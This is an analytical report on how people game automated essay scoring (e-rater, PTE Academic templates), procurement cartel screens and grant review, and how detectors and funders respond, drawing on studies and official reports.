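None of the essays meant anything, so the difference between a 4 and a 6 can't reflect the quality of an argument. The only essay e-rater did not score had 1,071 words, which was over the limit.

### A detector for nonsense

ETS responded by developing a screen for essays generated by Perelman's program. Cahill and colleagues used the program to generate 106,239 essays for five writing tasks from real tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on several tasks, but scores didn't change on the task in which English learners compare two sources.

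The researchers then trained a classifier, using the same features as e-rater, to separate the nonsense from real essays that e-rater had scored about as highly. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held out from training. They also ran it on 434,656 essays from actual tests, and it flagged 90 (this total comes from their count by task; their abstract gives 76, the number for one task alone). Human raters had given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or judged them unscorable, so the classifier posed little risk to honest writers.

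The detector worked so well because the nonsense essays were extreme. Their word-rarity values did not overlap with those of real essays. A linear formula with a positive weight gives more credit for a higher value, even an implausible one, whereas a classifier can use an implausible value to flag an essay.

This also means the detector can miss a student who adds a few rare words, because the essay stays within the normal range. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to catch, though they doubt that a little nonsense would raise the score as much. They also tried a more general test that measures how closely an essay's words relate to one another. It separated nonsense from real writing well on four tasks, but the two overlapped considerably on the comparison task.

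Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem". Nobody can run his program in an exam room, and he had built it to show that the engine ignores meaning. He thought the danger came from coaches, who can teach students to write long essays and memorize rare words, which a nonsense detector would not flag. ETS's researchers agree that students are unlikely to write the kind of gibberish his program produces, but they see it as exposing one of many weaknesses that developers find and fix one by one.

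The nonsense essays are good evidence against using e-rater as the only scorer, which Powers and colleagues had already warned about in 2001. But they are weak evidence that such essays raised anyone's score on the real GRE, because a person also reads each essay.

How much protection the human reader gives depends on how ETS combines the human and e-rater scores. In *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) describe a design in which e-rater only checks the human score. If the two scores differ by no more than half a point, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores. Under this design, a test taker gains almost nothing by fooling the engine, though doing so may keep a lenient human score from being checked by a second reader.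 But according to a later ETS web page quoted by Perelman, ETS averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree. If the permitted gap was still half a point, fooling the engine could raise an essay's score by up to a quarter of a point.

ETS adopted the cautious design after comparing human and e-rater scores on GRE essays from 2006 and 2007. On the opinion essay, the engine scored test takers in China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. Other ETS researchers, quoted by Perelman, suggested that Chinese coaching schools might be the cause. Their students memorized long passages, which human raters marked down as slightly off topic but the engine scored highly as fluent and correct. Perelman notes that e-rater also missed more than half of all errors with "a" and "the", which is another possible reason for the gap. If coaching explains even part of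 the gap, it is better evidence of a real danger than any nonsense essay, because these were ordinary test takers trying to get into graduate school.

### Templates

Supervision limits test takers' use of essays written by language models. Such an essay would probably score well on e-rater's features because it has few errors and a varied vocabulary. Someone writing an application essay at home can paste one in, but a test taker in a test center would have to memorize essays beforehand, which is impractical when the test draws on a large pool of questions.

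Some test takers game machine-scored tests with template responses, which are memorized answers with gaps for the topic that can be used for almost any question. Hughes and Clesham (2024), who work for Pearson, call this by far the most common way of gaming PTE Academic in *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*. Templates work for speaking as well as writing. Some test takers describe an image with a memorized introduction and conclusion, and between them list colors and numbers that they may have chosen before seeing the image.

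PTE Academic has rejected off-topic answers since its launch in 2009, but a good template looks relevant to nearly every topic. Even expert raters struggle to recognize one at first. They usually give the writer the benefit of the doubt until they have read nearly the same words in several other essays.

Coaches also give advice that has little to do with how the software works. Hughes and Clesham report that some test takers speak like robots or imitate a British accent because someone told them the computer scores it higher. Others try to avoid mistakes by repeating only part of a sentence when they should repeat all of it. These tactics may well lower their scores.

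### A detector for templates

In 2022, Pearson began automatically detecting templates in one writing task and two speaking tasks, and giving a zero to any answer that relied heavily on them. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes AuDITR, a detector for the essays.

Samant and colleagues' software starts from a list of known templates, which they split into smaller pieces because test takers mix parts of several. It compares short stretches of an essay with these pieces and with the question, allowing for small changes in wording, and counts the words that match neither, both in total and as a share of the essay. A classifier uses these and similar counts to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates. The researchers preferred this to a model that learns directly from the words of past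 essays, because such a model would mostly memorize old templates, while their software can take in new ones without retraining.

The study used 319 essays that experts had labeled as showing no, some or significant use of templates. Only significant use counted as gaming. A classifier was trained on 213 of the essays and tested on the other 106.

| Experts' label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
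| Significant use of templates | 32 | 23 |
| Some or none | 0 | 51 |

Experts judged that every essay the detector flagged was gamed, but the detector missed 42% of the gamed essays. Pearson accepts this because it considers a false accusation worse than a miss. However, the bottom row has only 51 essays, so the true false positive rate could be as high as about 6% even though none were observed.

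The labels are also not very reliable. In a separate set of 4,000 essays, two raters agreed 77% of the time on whether an essay used a template, a kappa of 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Samant and colleagues couldn't report the agreement for the 319 essays because the original ratings were lost as a result of Pearson's data retention rules.

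Hughes and Clesham report a larger check of Pearson's detection systems. Two people independently judged 2,000 essays and agreed on 1,530. Of those, the system flagged 16 that both people had passed. Hughes and Clesham give this as a rate of 1.04%, but some of the 1,530 essays were presumably gamed, so the rate among clean essays must be higher. After a second look, Pearson decided that all 16 contained a lot of template text and counted no false positives. In a similar check of 1,000 spoken answers, the two people agreed on 823, and the system flagged none that both had passed.

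Both checks leave out the answers on which the two people disagreed, almost a quarter of the essays. An honest writer is most at risk in these borderline cases. Good essays share phrases such as "on the contrary", and someone who has learned to write from model essays may use many of them. Pearson's reversal on the 16 essays may have been right, since the software drew on more templates than the raters knew. But the raters had judged independently, whereas the reviewers knew the system had flagged the essays.

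### How test takers responded

After the first version of AuDITR went into use, it flagged fewer and fewer essays. Samant and colleagues suspected that test takers had switched to new templates rather than stopped using them, and recent essays and social media posts confirmed it. Coaches were telling their followers that the algorithm had changed and that PTE had banned templates.

Pearson added the new templates to its list and built software to find others by looking for similar passages across many answers. The detection rate jumped with each update, then fell as test takers learned of it. Pearson has published the shape of the detection-rate curve but not the percentages or dates, so outsiders can't tell how many test takers used templates or how long an update remained effective.

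Searching the web misses templates that never appear online. *More on templates and human raters*, a post by the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources, points out that some students pay high fees for personal templates of this kind, which nobody else uses. Pearson's comparison of answers would also miss a template that only one person used. The detector therefore probably works better against free templates than expensive ones, which makes it easier for wealthier test takers to avoid, much as some applicants in the theoretical models can manipulate their submissions more easily than others.

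Samant and colleagues noticed that online coaching videos increasingly told viewers to address the question, fill the gaps in a template with more than single words, and write the added text without errors. Following that advice requires some knowledge of English. If a template leaves enough room for original writing, using it well becomes almost as hard as answering the question without one, and the test again measures something close to what it should.

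### Human markers and new tasks

Because people disagree about borderline answers, Pearson had set its detector to penalize only the clearest cases. In 2024 it announced that human raters would also score the content of the two speaking tasks. The software, which can compare an answer with thousands of others, classes the evidence of gaming as significant, some or little. The raters see this result and can judge whether the test taker made a real attempt at the question. A senior rater settles any disagreement over the score.

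A year later, Pearson (2025) announced that PTE Academic would change again on August 7. The test would add two speaking tasks, in which test takers respond to an everyday situation and summarize a group discussion, and human experts would work with AI to detect copied answers. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, people now mark the content of answers to seven of the 22 question types, including the essay and both new tasks. If a person and the software give different scores, a second person decides. Only the software scores pronunciation and fluency, which Pearson says protects test takers from accent bias.

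It is unclear whether any of this has reduced gaming. Pearson's announcements give no figures on templates or scores before and after August 2025. The closest thing to a test predates the 2024 change. Hughes and Clesham calculated speaking scores for 998 people with and without human marking, and the two sets correlated at 0.95, so the human marks made little difference to most people. But the scores came from a field test, where people probably had less reason to game than in a real one. The raters also couldn't see the detector's findings, and showing raters those findings was the main change in the new system.

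Alfa PTE, a company that sells practice for the test, advised in its *PTE Academic Update August 2025* that templates might still be acceptable if test takers filled them with material specific to the topic. This matches the shift Samant and colleagues had already seen, but one company's advice doesn't show what its customers did or how they scored.

ETS has also rewritten GRE questions to ask for something specific, such as the unstated assumptions in an argument, partly to discourage general memorized answers. In a trial with 17,356 essays, e-rater agreed with human raters about as well on the new questions as on the old ones. The trial did not measure whether memorizing became less common, and its participants had little reason to memorize answers, since their essays didn't count. Hughes and Clesham also want tasks that are harder to prepare for, but they expect motivated test takers to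 learn to game those tasks too.

### What honest test takers paid

The clearest risk to honest test takers is an undeserved zero. Pearson's first system gave no partial penalties, so a wrongly flagged answer would lose all credit, and the published checks are too small or too selective to show how often this happened. Human marking should reduce the risk in borderline cases, though a warning from the software may make raters more suspicious.

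Engines can also misjudge people who aren't gaming them. In the GRE comparison, e-rater scored African American test takers' essays on one task up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human raters did. Perelman suspects that the engine is better at spotting nonstandard verb forms than other errors. ETS's use of e-rater as a check would have corrected most of this difference, but Ramineni and colleagues expected that 41% of essays on one task and 47% on the other would still need a second human rater. This still saved ETS money, because it had previously paid for two raters on every essay.

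Other harms depend on how institutions use the scores. A visa applicant who needs a fixed score is not directly harmed when someone else games the test, unless the government later raises the requirement because too many people pass. Applicants to graduate school compete with one another, so one applicant's inflated score can keep another out. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, argues that machine scoring separates students by whether they know the tricks. Perelman adds that poorer students may believe the official advice to concentrate on critical thinking, while richer ones pay someone to tell them what the engine counts.

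The extra human marking does not seem to have made the PTE much more expensive or much slower to return scores. Pearson said the August 2025 changes would not affect the test's price and that nearly everyone would still get their scores within two days.

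## Bidding records from public procurement

Unlike test takers, who mostly act alone, firms that bid for public contracts can agree beforehand who will win. They also leave better records, because some governments store the price of every bid, including the losing ones. Economists can therefore search for signs of collusion years later. In a few of these records, cartels appear to have changed how they bid to avoid getting caught.

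### How a cartel arranges a tender

A cartel chooses the winner before anyone bids. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe the usual arrangement. The chosen firm submits the lowest bid, and the others submit cover bids, higher bids that make the tender look competitive. Members may take turns winning, or each may keep the contracts it already has. The threat of a price war deters members from undercutting the chosen winner.

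In 2023, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined ten demolition firms a total of more than £60 million for rigging bids on 19 contracts. According to the CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), one firm gave a rival its pricing document and told it to bid about 8% to 10% higher and propose a longer schedule. Some winners agreed to compensate the losers, in one case with more than £500,000, and some firms used false invoices to hide the payments.

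An official who sees only one tender has little reason to doubt a well-prepared cover bid, but comparing many tenders can reveal a pattern. In some Japanese auctions with a secret maximum price, the firms bid again if every first bid is too high. Between 2003 and 2005, the firm with the lowest first bid also bid lowest in the second round more than 95% of the time. This happened even when the two lowest first bids were almost equal, a situation in which honest competitors should have swapped places about half the time. The firms in second and third place did swap about half the time, which makes sense if a cartel had chosen the first firm to win and didn't care which of the others came second.

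In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, agreed that each would keep supplying milk to the same school districts. A firm can also keep a contract for honest reasons, such as being close to the customer, so repeat wins alone are weak evidence of collusion. To account for this, Chassang and Kawai compare firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Near Cincinnati, roughly 80% of the narrow winners had held the contract before, compared with about 20% of the narrow losers. Outside the cartel's area, the shares were about 50% and 43%.

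The dairies and the Japanese firms placed these bids long before economists published the tests, so they had no reason to hide these particular patterns, though other firms may have had one.

### Missing bids

A cartel that knows about screens for unusually close bids can keep its bids apart. In *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, Ortner and colleagues suggest that this happened in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier research had found evidence of collusion. They studied about 400 auctions held between May 2007 and October 2009, typically with five bidders and a winning bid of about $98,000.

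Almost no losing bid in Tsuchiura came very close to the winning one. Winning bids also stayed slightly below the public maximum price, although a cartel would normally want to charge as much as it could. Similar gaps between bids appear in auctions held by Japan's transport ministry and by towns in the Tohoku region.

An honest firm that kept winning by a clear margin would be giving up money. For example, a hypothetical firm has won 200 contracts at 10 million yen each. If it had bid 1% more every time, it would have lost only the contracts on which a rival had bid less than 1% above it. If there were none, it could have earned 100,000 yen more per contract, or 20 million yen more in total, for the same work.

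Ortner and colleagues turn this into a test. Let D(ρ) be the share of auctions that a firm would have won if it had raised all its bids by a fraction ρ. The firm fails the test if

[log D(ρ) − log D(0)] / log(1 + ρ) > −1 + μ,

where μ is a small safety margin. Roughly, it fails if bidding 1% more would have cost it less than 1% of its contracts, or fewer than two in the example. Its revenue would then have risen while it did no more work, so it would have gained whatever its costs were.

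An honest firm should usually be far from this limit. If each contract cost 9 million yen to carry out, the firm's profit would be 1 million yen per contract at the original price and 1.1 million at the higher one. Bidding higher would increase its total profit unless it lost at least 19 of the 200 contracts, so an honest firm should have faced close rivals for about that many. The test uses the looser limit because regulators rarely know firms' costs. A firm can misjudge its rivals in a single auction, but over hundreds of auctions it should notice that it could charge more.

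The gap is therefore good evidence of collusion. Ortner and colleagues add that missing bids are more common when winning prices are high. In industries that the authorities investigated for bid-rigging, missing bids are also more common before the investigation than after it.

The evidence that screening caused the gap is weaker, and Ortner and colleagues call it only suggestive. They don't compare bids from before and after a regulator began to flag close bids. They also mention research showing that a cartel with a mediator who coordinates the bids can produce the same pattern. More simply, the cartel may want a safety margin, so that a small mistake in one bid doesn't give the contract to the wrong firm. The British demolition firm that asked for bids 8% to 10% above its own probably did so more to avoid losing the contract than to pass a statistical test.

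Whatever its cause, the gap gives regulators something else to look for. Checks for too many close bids and for too few can both be safe tests, so a regulator can use them together.

### Screens trained on past cartels

An authority can train software on cartels that courts have convicted, rather than derive a test from theory. Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues did this in *Public procurement cartels*, using 73 cartels from Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. They labeled as rigged 6,548 contracts that the convicted firms won while their cartel was active, and as honest 9,068 contracts that the same firms won afterward.

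Their best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Its inputs included the number of bids, the use of subcontractors, the final price compared with the buyer's estimate, and the first digits of prices. In many natural collections of numbers, about 30% start with a 1, so a very different pattern may mean that someone has manipulated the prices.

No single clue identifies every cartel. If members stay away from each other's tenders, there will be few bids, but if they submit cover bids, there may be many. A model that combines several clues can learn to detect both kinds of cartel.

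The model correctly classified 70% to 84% of the contracts held out of its training. When the researchers trained and tested it on a single cartel, as most earlier research had done, it classified 97% correctly (according to the abstract; the introduction gives 94%). A single cartel tends to repeat its habits, which makes it easier to recognize. Calling every contract honest would be right about 58% of the time, the share labeled honest in the data.

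Some of the labels are probably wrong. Court records rarely identified individual rigged contracts, so Fazekas and colleagues labeled every contract the convicted firms had won during the cartel as rigged, in any market. Some of the contracts they labeled honest may also have been rigged. Kawai and Nakabayashi found signs that after receiving warning letters, Japanese firms kept colluding but hid it better. If convicted firms in Europe did the same, the model would have learned to classify well-hidden collusion as honest competition.

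Even perfect labels would not show how well the model detects cartels that know about it, because the cartels in the data bid before it existed and had no reason to evade it. Those cartels may also have been easier to spot than most, since the CMA cites research suggesting that authorities discover fewer than a fifth of all cartels.

How much a cartel could lower its risk score depends on which features the model relies on. Firms can share their profits through informal payments instead of subcontracts, which sometimes appear in procurement data. But they can't hide a high price without giving up their profit. A screen that gave more weight to prices would probably be harder to game, even if it did slightly worse on past cases. However, the buyer's estimate, which would help show whether a price is high, is often missing from the European data.

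The model can also raise many false alarms. The CMA reports that it found suspicious patterns in about a third of 3.3 million contracts. Suppose that only 2% of contracts are rigged, which is the CMA's own cautious assumption for Britain, and that the model is right about 70% of both rigged and honest contracts. It would then flag

0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.30 ≈ 31%

of all contracts, and fewer than one in twenty of those would be rigged. With 84% accuracy, it would be about one in ten. Fazekas and colleagues suggest using the results as a starting point for investigations, which is sensible, but they are poor evidence that a third of contracts are rigged.

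Screens in regular use have still led to cases. In 2018, Brazil's Cérebro prompted an investigation of 14 companies across more than 500 firefighting tenders. In 2025, the Brazilian authority opened proceedings against 16 companies over engineering tenders from 2016 to 2024, again based partly on Cérebro's results. If the allegations are true, some firms kept leaving recognizable patterns for six years after the first investigation. Korea's system helped identify ten cases in eight years. These cases show that some cartels adapt poorly or not at all, but not how many others went undetected.

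An authority could learn more by recording how its screen scored cartels that whistleblowers later exposed. Lower scores for newer cartels than for older ones would suggest adaptation.

### A screening tool that anyone could study

In 2017, the CMA released free software that public buyers could use to check their own tenders. According to the CMA's *Screening for cartels* (2017), buyers could email for a login and download it. The software ran twelve tests on the number and pattern of bids, their prices and the bid documents, including hidden information about where a file came from. It combined the results into a suspicion score.

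Sanchez-Graells (2019), in *‘Screening for Cartels’ in Public Procurement*, concluded that the tool would be "fool's gold" for any authority that adopted it. He argued that publishing it would show cartels what to avoid, making the easiest cases less common. A more careful cartel could then pass the tests, and the buyer might wrongly conclude that the bidders had competed.

The CMA withdrew the tool on January 20, 2020. The OECD blames poor design and a lack of data. Each buyer ran a separate copy on its own tenders, so the software couldn't learn from all of them together. Its designers had also chosen and weighted the tests from theory, without training them on a large set of real tenders. The OECD gives no example of a cartel that used the tool to avoid detection, so Sanchez-Graells's warning remains plausible but untested.

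The CMA now runs its own Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool and has tried it with several government departments, in trials that it says have begun to produce leads for investigations. It wants the program to be well known so that it deters collusion. It also wants the government to report how many leads screening produces and how much it saves, but not to share methods that could help firms evade it. This compromise seems reasonable for tests that firms can easily get around, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check how often the tool flags honest firms.

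The CMA's other main problem is that Britain does not collect losing bids centrally, and secrecy doesn't solve it. Without a central record, nobody can systematically check whether bids are suspiciously close together or far apart.

### Staying below a threshold

When a check applies only above a certain size, firms can avoid it by staying below the limit, even if they don't know how it works. Ortner and colleagues cite studies by Wollmann and by Cunningham and others, which found that mergers bunch just below the size at which they attract more regulatory scrutiny.

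Bunching is fairly easy to measure. If nobody responded to the limit, there should be about as many mergers just below it as just above. A surplus below and a shortage above suggest that firms adjusted their deals. Some may only have wanted to avoid delay and paperwork, so bunching doesn't show that they had anything to hide. But the check will miss any harmful mergers among them.

### Quality scores that cartels could not predict

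A buyer can also try to make collusion harder. Japan's transport ministry seems to have done this when it introduced its scoring auctions, mainly from 2005. Before that, it gave nearly every contract to the lowest bidder. Ortner and colleagues compare prices under the two systems, as a percentage of the ministry's maximum price.

| | Lowest price wins | Quality points divided by price |
|---|---|---|
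| All contracts: winning bid | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| All contracts: second-lowest price | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| Contracts over 200 million yen: winning bid | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Contracts over 200 million yen: second-lowest price | 97.6% | 90.9% |

Prices fell, even though winning proposals earned an average of 112 points, compared with 100 for a proposal that just met the standard. If the firms had been competing honestly, prices should have risen, because firms would have offered better work to earn more points, and better work costs more. The ministry seems to have paid less for better work, though firms earn points for what they promise, which may differ from what they build.

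Ortner and colleagues explain the fall by the uncertainty in the points. Suppose a cartel wants firm A to win at 94 million yen and has firm B bid 98 million. Both proposals deserve 150 points, but the ministry's engineers are equally likely to give each 5 points too many or 5 too few. A quarter of the time, A gets 145 and B gets 155, so B wins with 1.58 points per million yen against A's 1.54. A could guarantee a win by bidding less than about 91.7 million yen, but that would lower the price the cartel was trying to keep up.

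The uncertainty also makes cheating harder to detect. B might secretly write a better proposal than the cartel agreed on. The ministry publishes prices and points but not the proposals, so A can't tell whether B cheated or was lucky. If the cartel punishes every unexpected result, it starts price wars when no one has cheated, but if it punishes none, its members can cheat safely. A lower price makes cheating less tempting because each contract won by cheating is worth less.

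The ministry offers some contracts every year, such as the upkeep of a flowerbed at a dam, and the bids on these show more closely what the firms were doing. In the old auctions, a firm that narrowly had the lowest price was 51 percentage points more likely to be the previous winner than a firm whose price was slightly higher. In the scoring auctions, the gap was 65 points, so the firms apparently still arranged their prices to favor the previous winner. But when Ortner and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won or lost on their final scores, the previous winner no longer had a clear advantage, because the engineers' grades had disrupted the arrangement.

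Other explanations fit less well. The ministry opened many tenders to more firms at about the time scoring began, but prices also fell then on its large contracts, which had been open for years in most regions. A change in the maximum price is an unlikely cause on the yearly contracts, where it hardly moved. If honest firms had cut their prices to protect themselves from an unlucky grade, the second-lowest price should still have risen, but it fell.

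After the ministry introduced scoring in some auctions, prices also fell in those that still used price alone. Honest firms would have had little reason to bid less in these auctions because the ministry had changed others. A cartel would have had a reason, because its members had less future profit to lose if they cheated and the cartel broke up.

The comparison covers only about the first two years of scoring, so it is less clear how long the benefit lasted. The suspicious firms that later received Kawai and Nakabayashi's letters were still winning the same kind of auction at about 95% of the maximum price. These firms don't represent all bidders, but collusion had evidently survived the change, and some cartels may have learned to cope with uncertain scores.

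Grading errors also hurt honest firms. If two honest firms offer the same price and their proposals deserve 153 and 150 points, the same errors make the better firm lose a quarter of the time, and the public gets the worse proposal. A firm that expects such errors may cut its price to improve its chance of winning, which helps the buyer but reduces the firm's reward for having a better proposal.

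Subjective grades also let a corrupt official favor a friend. The ministry reduced this risk by having a committee of engineers grade the proposals and keeping the engineers' identities secret during their terms. Officials can also tilt the scoring rule toward a particular firm. In *Rigging the Scores*, Chen (2025) estimates that evaluating calls for tender anonymously could raise social welfare by 10% by removing suspicious rules and attracting more bidders.

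Minimum prices are another way to weaken a cartel, according to Chassang and Kawai. If no firm can bid below a certain price, a price war does less damage, so cartel members who cheat have less to fear. When Japanese towns introduced minimum prices, bids fell and more firms took part in auctions that had probably been rigged. A buyer has to set the minimum toward the low end of past winning bids, since too high a minimum would raise prices.

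### AI evaluation of bids in late 2026

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of a bidder gaming an AI evaluator. This is only weak evidence that bidders don't do it, because the systems are new, most bids are confidential, and it can take years to learn whether the winner did good work. The concern that bidders in Zhejiang will write for the software is still a prediction.

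Rules on AI evaluation of bids are also at an early stage. The US government had no acquisition rule on the subject when Federal News Network reported on it in October. The government is rewriting its acquisition rules, including the part on negotiated contracts, as the law firm Wiley describes in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, has issued an AI policy that those agencies can already use, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). But the policy deals with a different problem from the use of AI to judge bids. The draft that *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) covered in July was about how agencies buy language models.

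Bidders' use of AI may already be making proposals harder to tell apart. Federal News Network's *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), a commentary linked to a proposal-management company, argues that a well-written proposal is now just the minimum. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, so the claim is better treated as informed opinion than as measurement.

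The Japanese auctions suggest that giving the same proposal the same score every time, which buyers usually want, could also help a cartel. If its members could run the buyer's model on their proposals beforehand, they might be able to ensure that the chosen firm wins. Ortner and colleagues give a similar warning about explicit scoring formulas based only on objective information. Variation in a language model's scores would not necessarily prevent such collusion, because the firms could run the model many times and learn which proposal usually scores higher.

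Zhejiang may be a good place to start measuring gaming, because officials there already compare the software's results with the experts' scores. If the software increasingly favored bids that the experts rated lower, bidders might be adapting to it. To confirm this, officials would also have to check whether those bids led to worse projects.

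## Grant programs: more applications, similar texts and AI triage

That bidders will write for AI evaluators is still mostly a prediction, but research funders have already seen applicants change what they submit. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, funders have received far more proposals, and those written with AI resemble earlier projects more closely. Because people still judge nearly all of these proposals, most of the evidence shows how applicants behave when writing takes less effort, rather than when software makes the decisions.

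### More applications

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how funders award money, collected application numbers from 12 of its partner funders, including the European Research Council (ERC), the Australian Research Council and Wellcome, a British medical charity. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Most of the growth came in 2025, when applications rose by about a third.

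Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the figures in *Nature*, think AI played a significant part because the growth began soon after ChatGPT's release. But they write that nobody can yet pinpoint the link, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Every funder's applicants got the same tools at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

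The growth also varied widely between programs. Applications rose by 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and by 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Both are for early-career researchers, who presumably had access to much the same software, so something besides AI must explain much of the difference.

Growth in applications can also cause further growth, because lower success rates push researchers to apply more often. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to Britain's UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants halved. An applicant's average chance of success therefore fell by almost three quarters, and a researcher who can't work without a grant now has to apply between three and four times as often for the same chance of getting one. This pressure would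 have increased applications even if nobody had used AI.

### The European Research Council's record year

The ERC's Starting Grants, worth up to €1.5 million over five years, show how hard it is to separate the causes. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) and UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026) give most of the figures for the last three calls.

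| Call | Proposals | Increase | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,928 | 13% | about 12% |
| 2026 | 4,807 | 22% | 8.8% |
| 2027 | 7,710 | 60% | about 4.8% (projected) |

The ERC also doubled the eligibility window for the 2027 call, from five years to ten. Researchers previously had to be between two and seven years past their PhD, and can now apply at any time in the first ten years, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). If the newly eligible researchers were about 60% as likely to apply as the others, they would account for the entire increase. If applications would otherwise have grown by another 22%, they would only have to be about 30% as likely. The ERC could largely settle how much of the increase came from the wider window by publishing how many applicants came from each year after the PhD.

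The success rate is also lower because the ERC expects to award at most 373 of these grants, down from 421 the year before. With 421 grants, the rate would have been about 5.5%.

The wider window can't directly explain the growth in the ERC's other programs. Proposals for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026, but nearly all of this growth came in 2025, and the number rose by only 3.9% in 2026 (ERC, 2026). This slowdown would be odd if better AI tools were the main cause of the growth, since the tools kept improving. Perhaps most established researchers who wanted to apply had already done so.

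### Why cheap writing brings in more proposals

The economic argument for blaming AI is still strong. Think Ordo!'s *Wissenschaft im Antragsmodus* (2026), an essay in a German newsletter, treats a proposal as an investment of time with an uncertain return. Suppose a researcher would give up 500 working days for a grant, and a proposal takes her 40 days. Applying is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is at least 8%. If AI cuts the work to 10 days, a 2% chance is enough, so she would now apply to a call with a 5% success rate that she would have skipped before.

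The effort of writing a proposal used to keep out people who thought they had little chance. But it also kept out good researchers who were too busy, so now that AI has reduced that effort, the pool could get better as well as bigger. Think Ordo! warns that AI has reduced the work of writing proposals more than the work of judging them, particularly at the ERC, which doesn't let its reviewers use AI to assess proposals. Applicants also ignore that each additional proposal makes everyone else wait longer for a decision and face more competition.

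So far, most applicants have probably used AI as a writing assistant. Rees expects a bigger change from AI agents, which could find a call, write a proposal based on a researcher's publications and submit it. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," he says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. That is an exaggeration where a funder asks for letters from partners or a university signature, but the cost of writing the text may soon be close to zero.

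### Proposals that resemble earlier projects

Making proposals easier to write may also change what researchers propose. A Northwestern University study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 public descriptions of funded projects from 2021 to 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the two main American funders of academic science, funded the projects. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes the results.

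The researchers estimated AI use from the text itself. AI use rose sharply from 2023 in both proposals and funded projects. Proposals that seemed to involve heavy AI use were closer in meaning to projects the same agency had recently funded.

The headline's "reduce" is too strong, because the study compared proposals that used AI with others that didn't. Researchers who turn to AI may have had more conventional ideas to begin with. The measurement could also create some of the link between AI use and lower originality. Methods that detect AI from text usually rely on words and patterns common in language models' output, so a bland proposal written by a person may be mistaken for AI writing and also resemble many earlier projects. This can't explain the sharp rise from 2023, but it could inflate the apparent loss of originality.

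It is also unclear whether the ideas became more alike or only the descriptions. A language model that rewrites an unusual proposal in standard phrases could make the text more similar to earlier proposals without changing the planned experiments. Reviewers might then overlook what is new about the project.

The link with success differed between the agencies.

| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding with heavy AI use | Higher | No clear difference |
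| Early publications from funded projects | More | No clear difference |

The funded projects' publications make it less certain that the NIH result reflects gaming. If AI had only made weak projects look better, the funded projects that used it should have turned out worse on average. Instead they produced more papers, although the extra papers were not among the most highly cited. AI may have helped good researchers explain their plans. Or people who write proposals with AI may also write papers with it, and so publish more without discovering more.

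Whatever the explanation, these applicants were writing for people. The NIH has barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyze proposals since 2023.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Reviewers for the Marie Curie fellowships score each proposal out of 100, and proposals that score below 70 can't be funded. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that only about 5% of proposals now fall below that threshold, down from about 20% in earlier years. They call this score compression, where scores bunch so closely near the top that they no longer separate proposals. They blame AI, which they say has made how well a proposal reads an unreliable sign of how good the science is.

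RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding* argues that AI raises the quality of the worst proposals but not of the best. Suppose one proposal deserves 95 points and another 89, and the reviewers' average for each is typically off by 3 points. The better proposal will score higher about 92% of the time. If AI lifts the weaker one to 93, that falls to about 68%.

The fall from 20% to 5% doesn't show that this has happened among the best proposals, however. The cut-off for funding is far above 70, so proposals scoring below 70 had no chance, and whether one of them gets 65 or 75 makes little difference to which proposals win. The choice depends on how closely scores bunch around the cut-off.

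In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, Munger passes on reports of applicants who scored 94 or 95 and still missed out, and considers the data "open-and-shut evidence that the system is broken". But the cut-off would have risen even if the spread of scores had stayed the same, because there were 142% more applications for the same number of fellowships. The share of applications the program can fund has fallen to about 41% of what it was. If it used to fund the top 15%, for example, it can now fund only the top 6%.

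For every 100 proposals the program received in 2022, it received 242 in 2025. If 20% fell below the threshold in 2022, the number of failing proposals on that scale dropped from 20 to about 12, even though the total more than doubled. The net increase therefore came entirely from proposals that reviewers thought were good.

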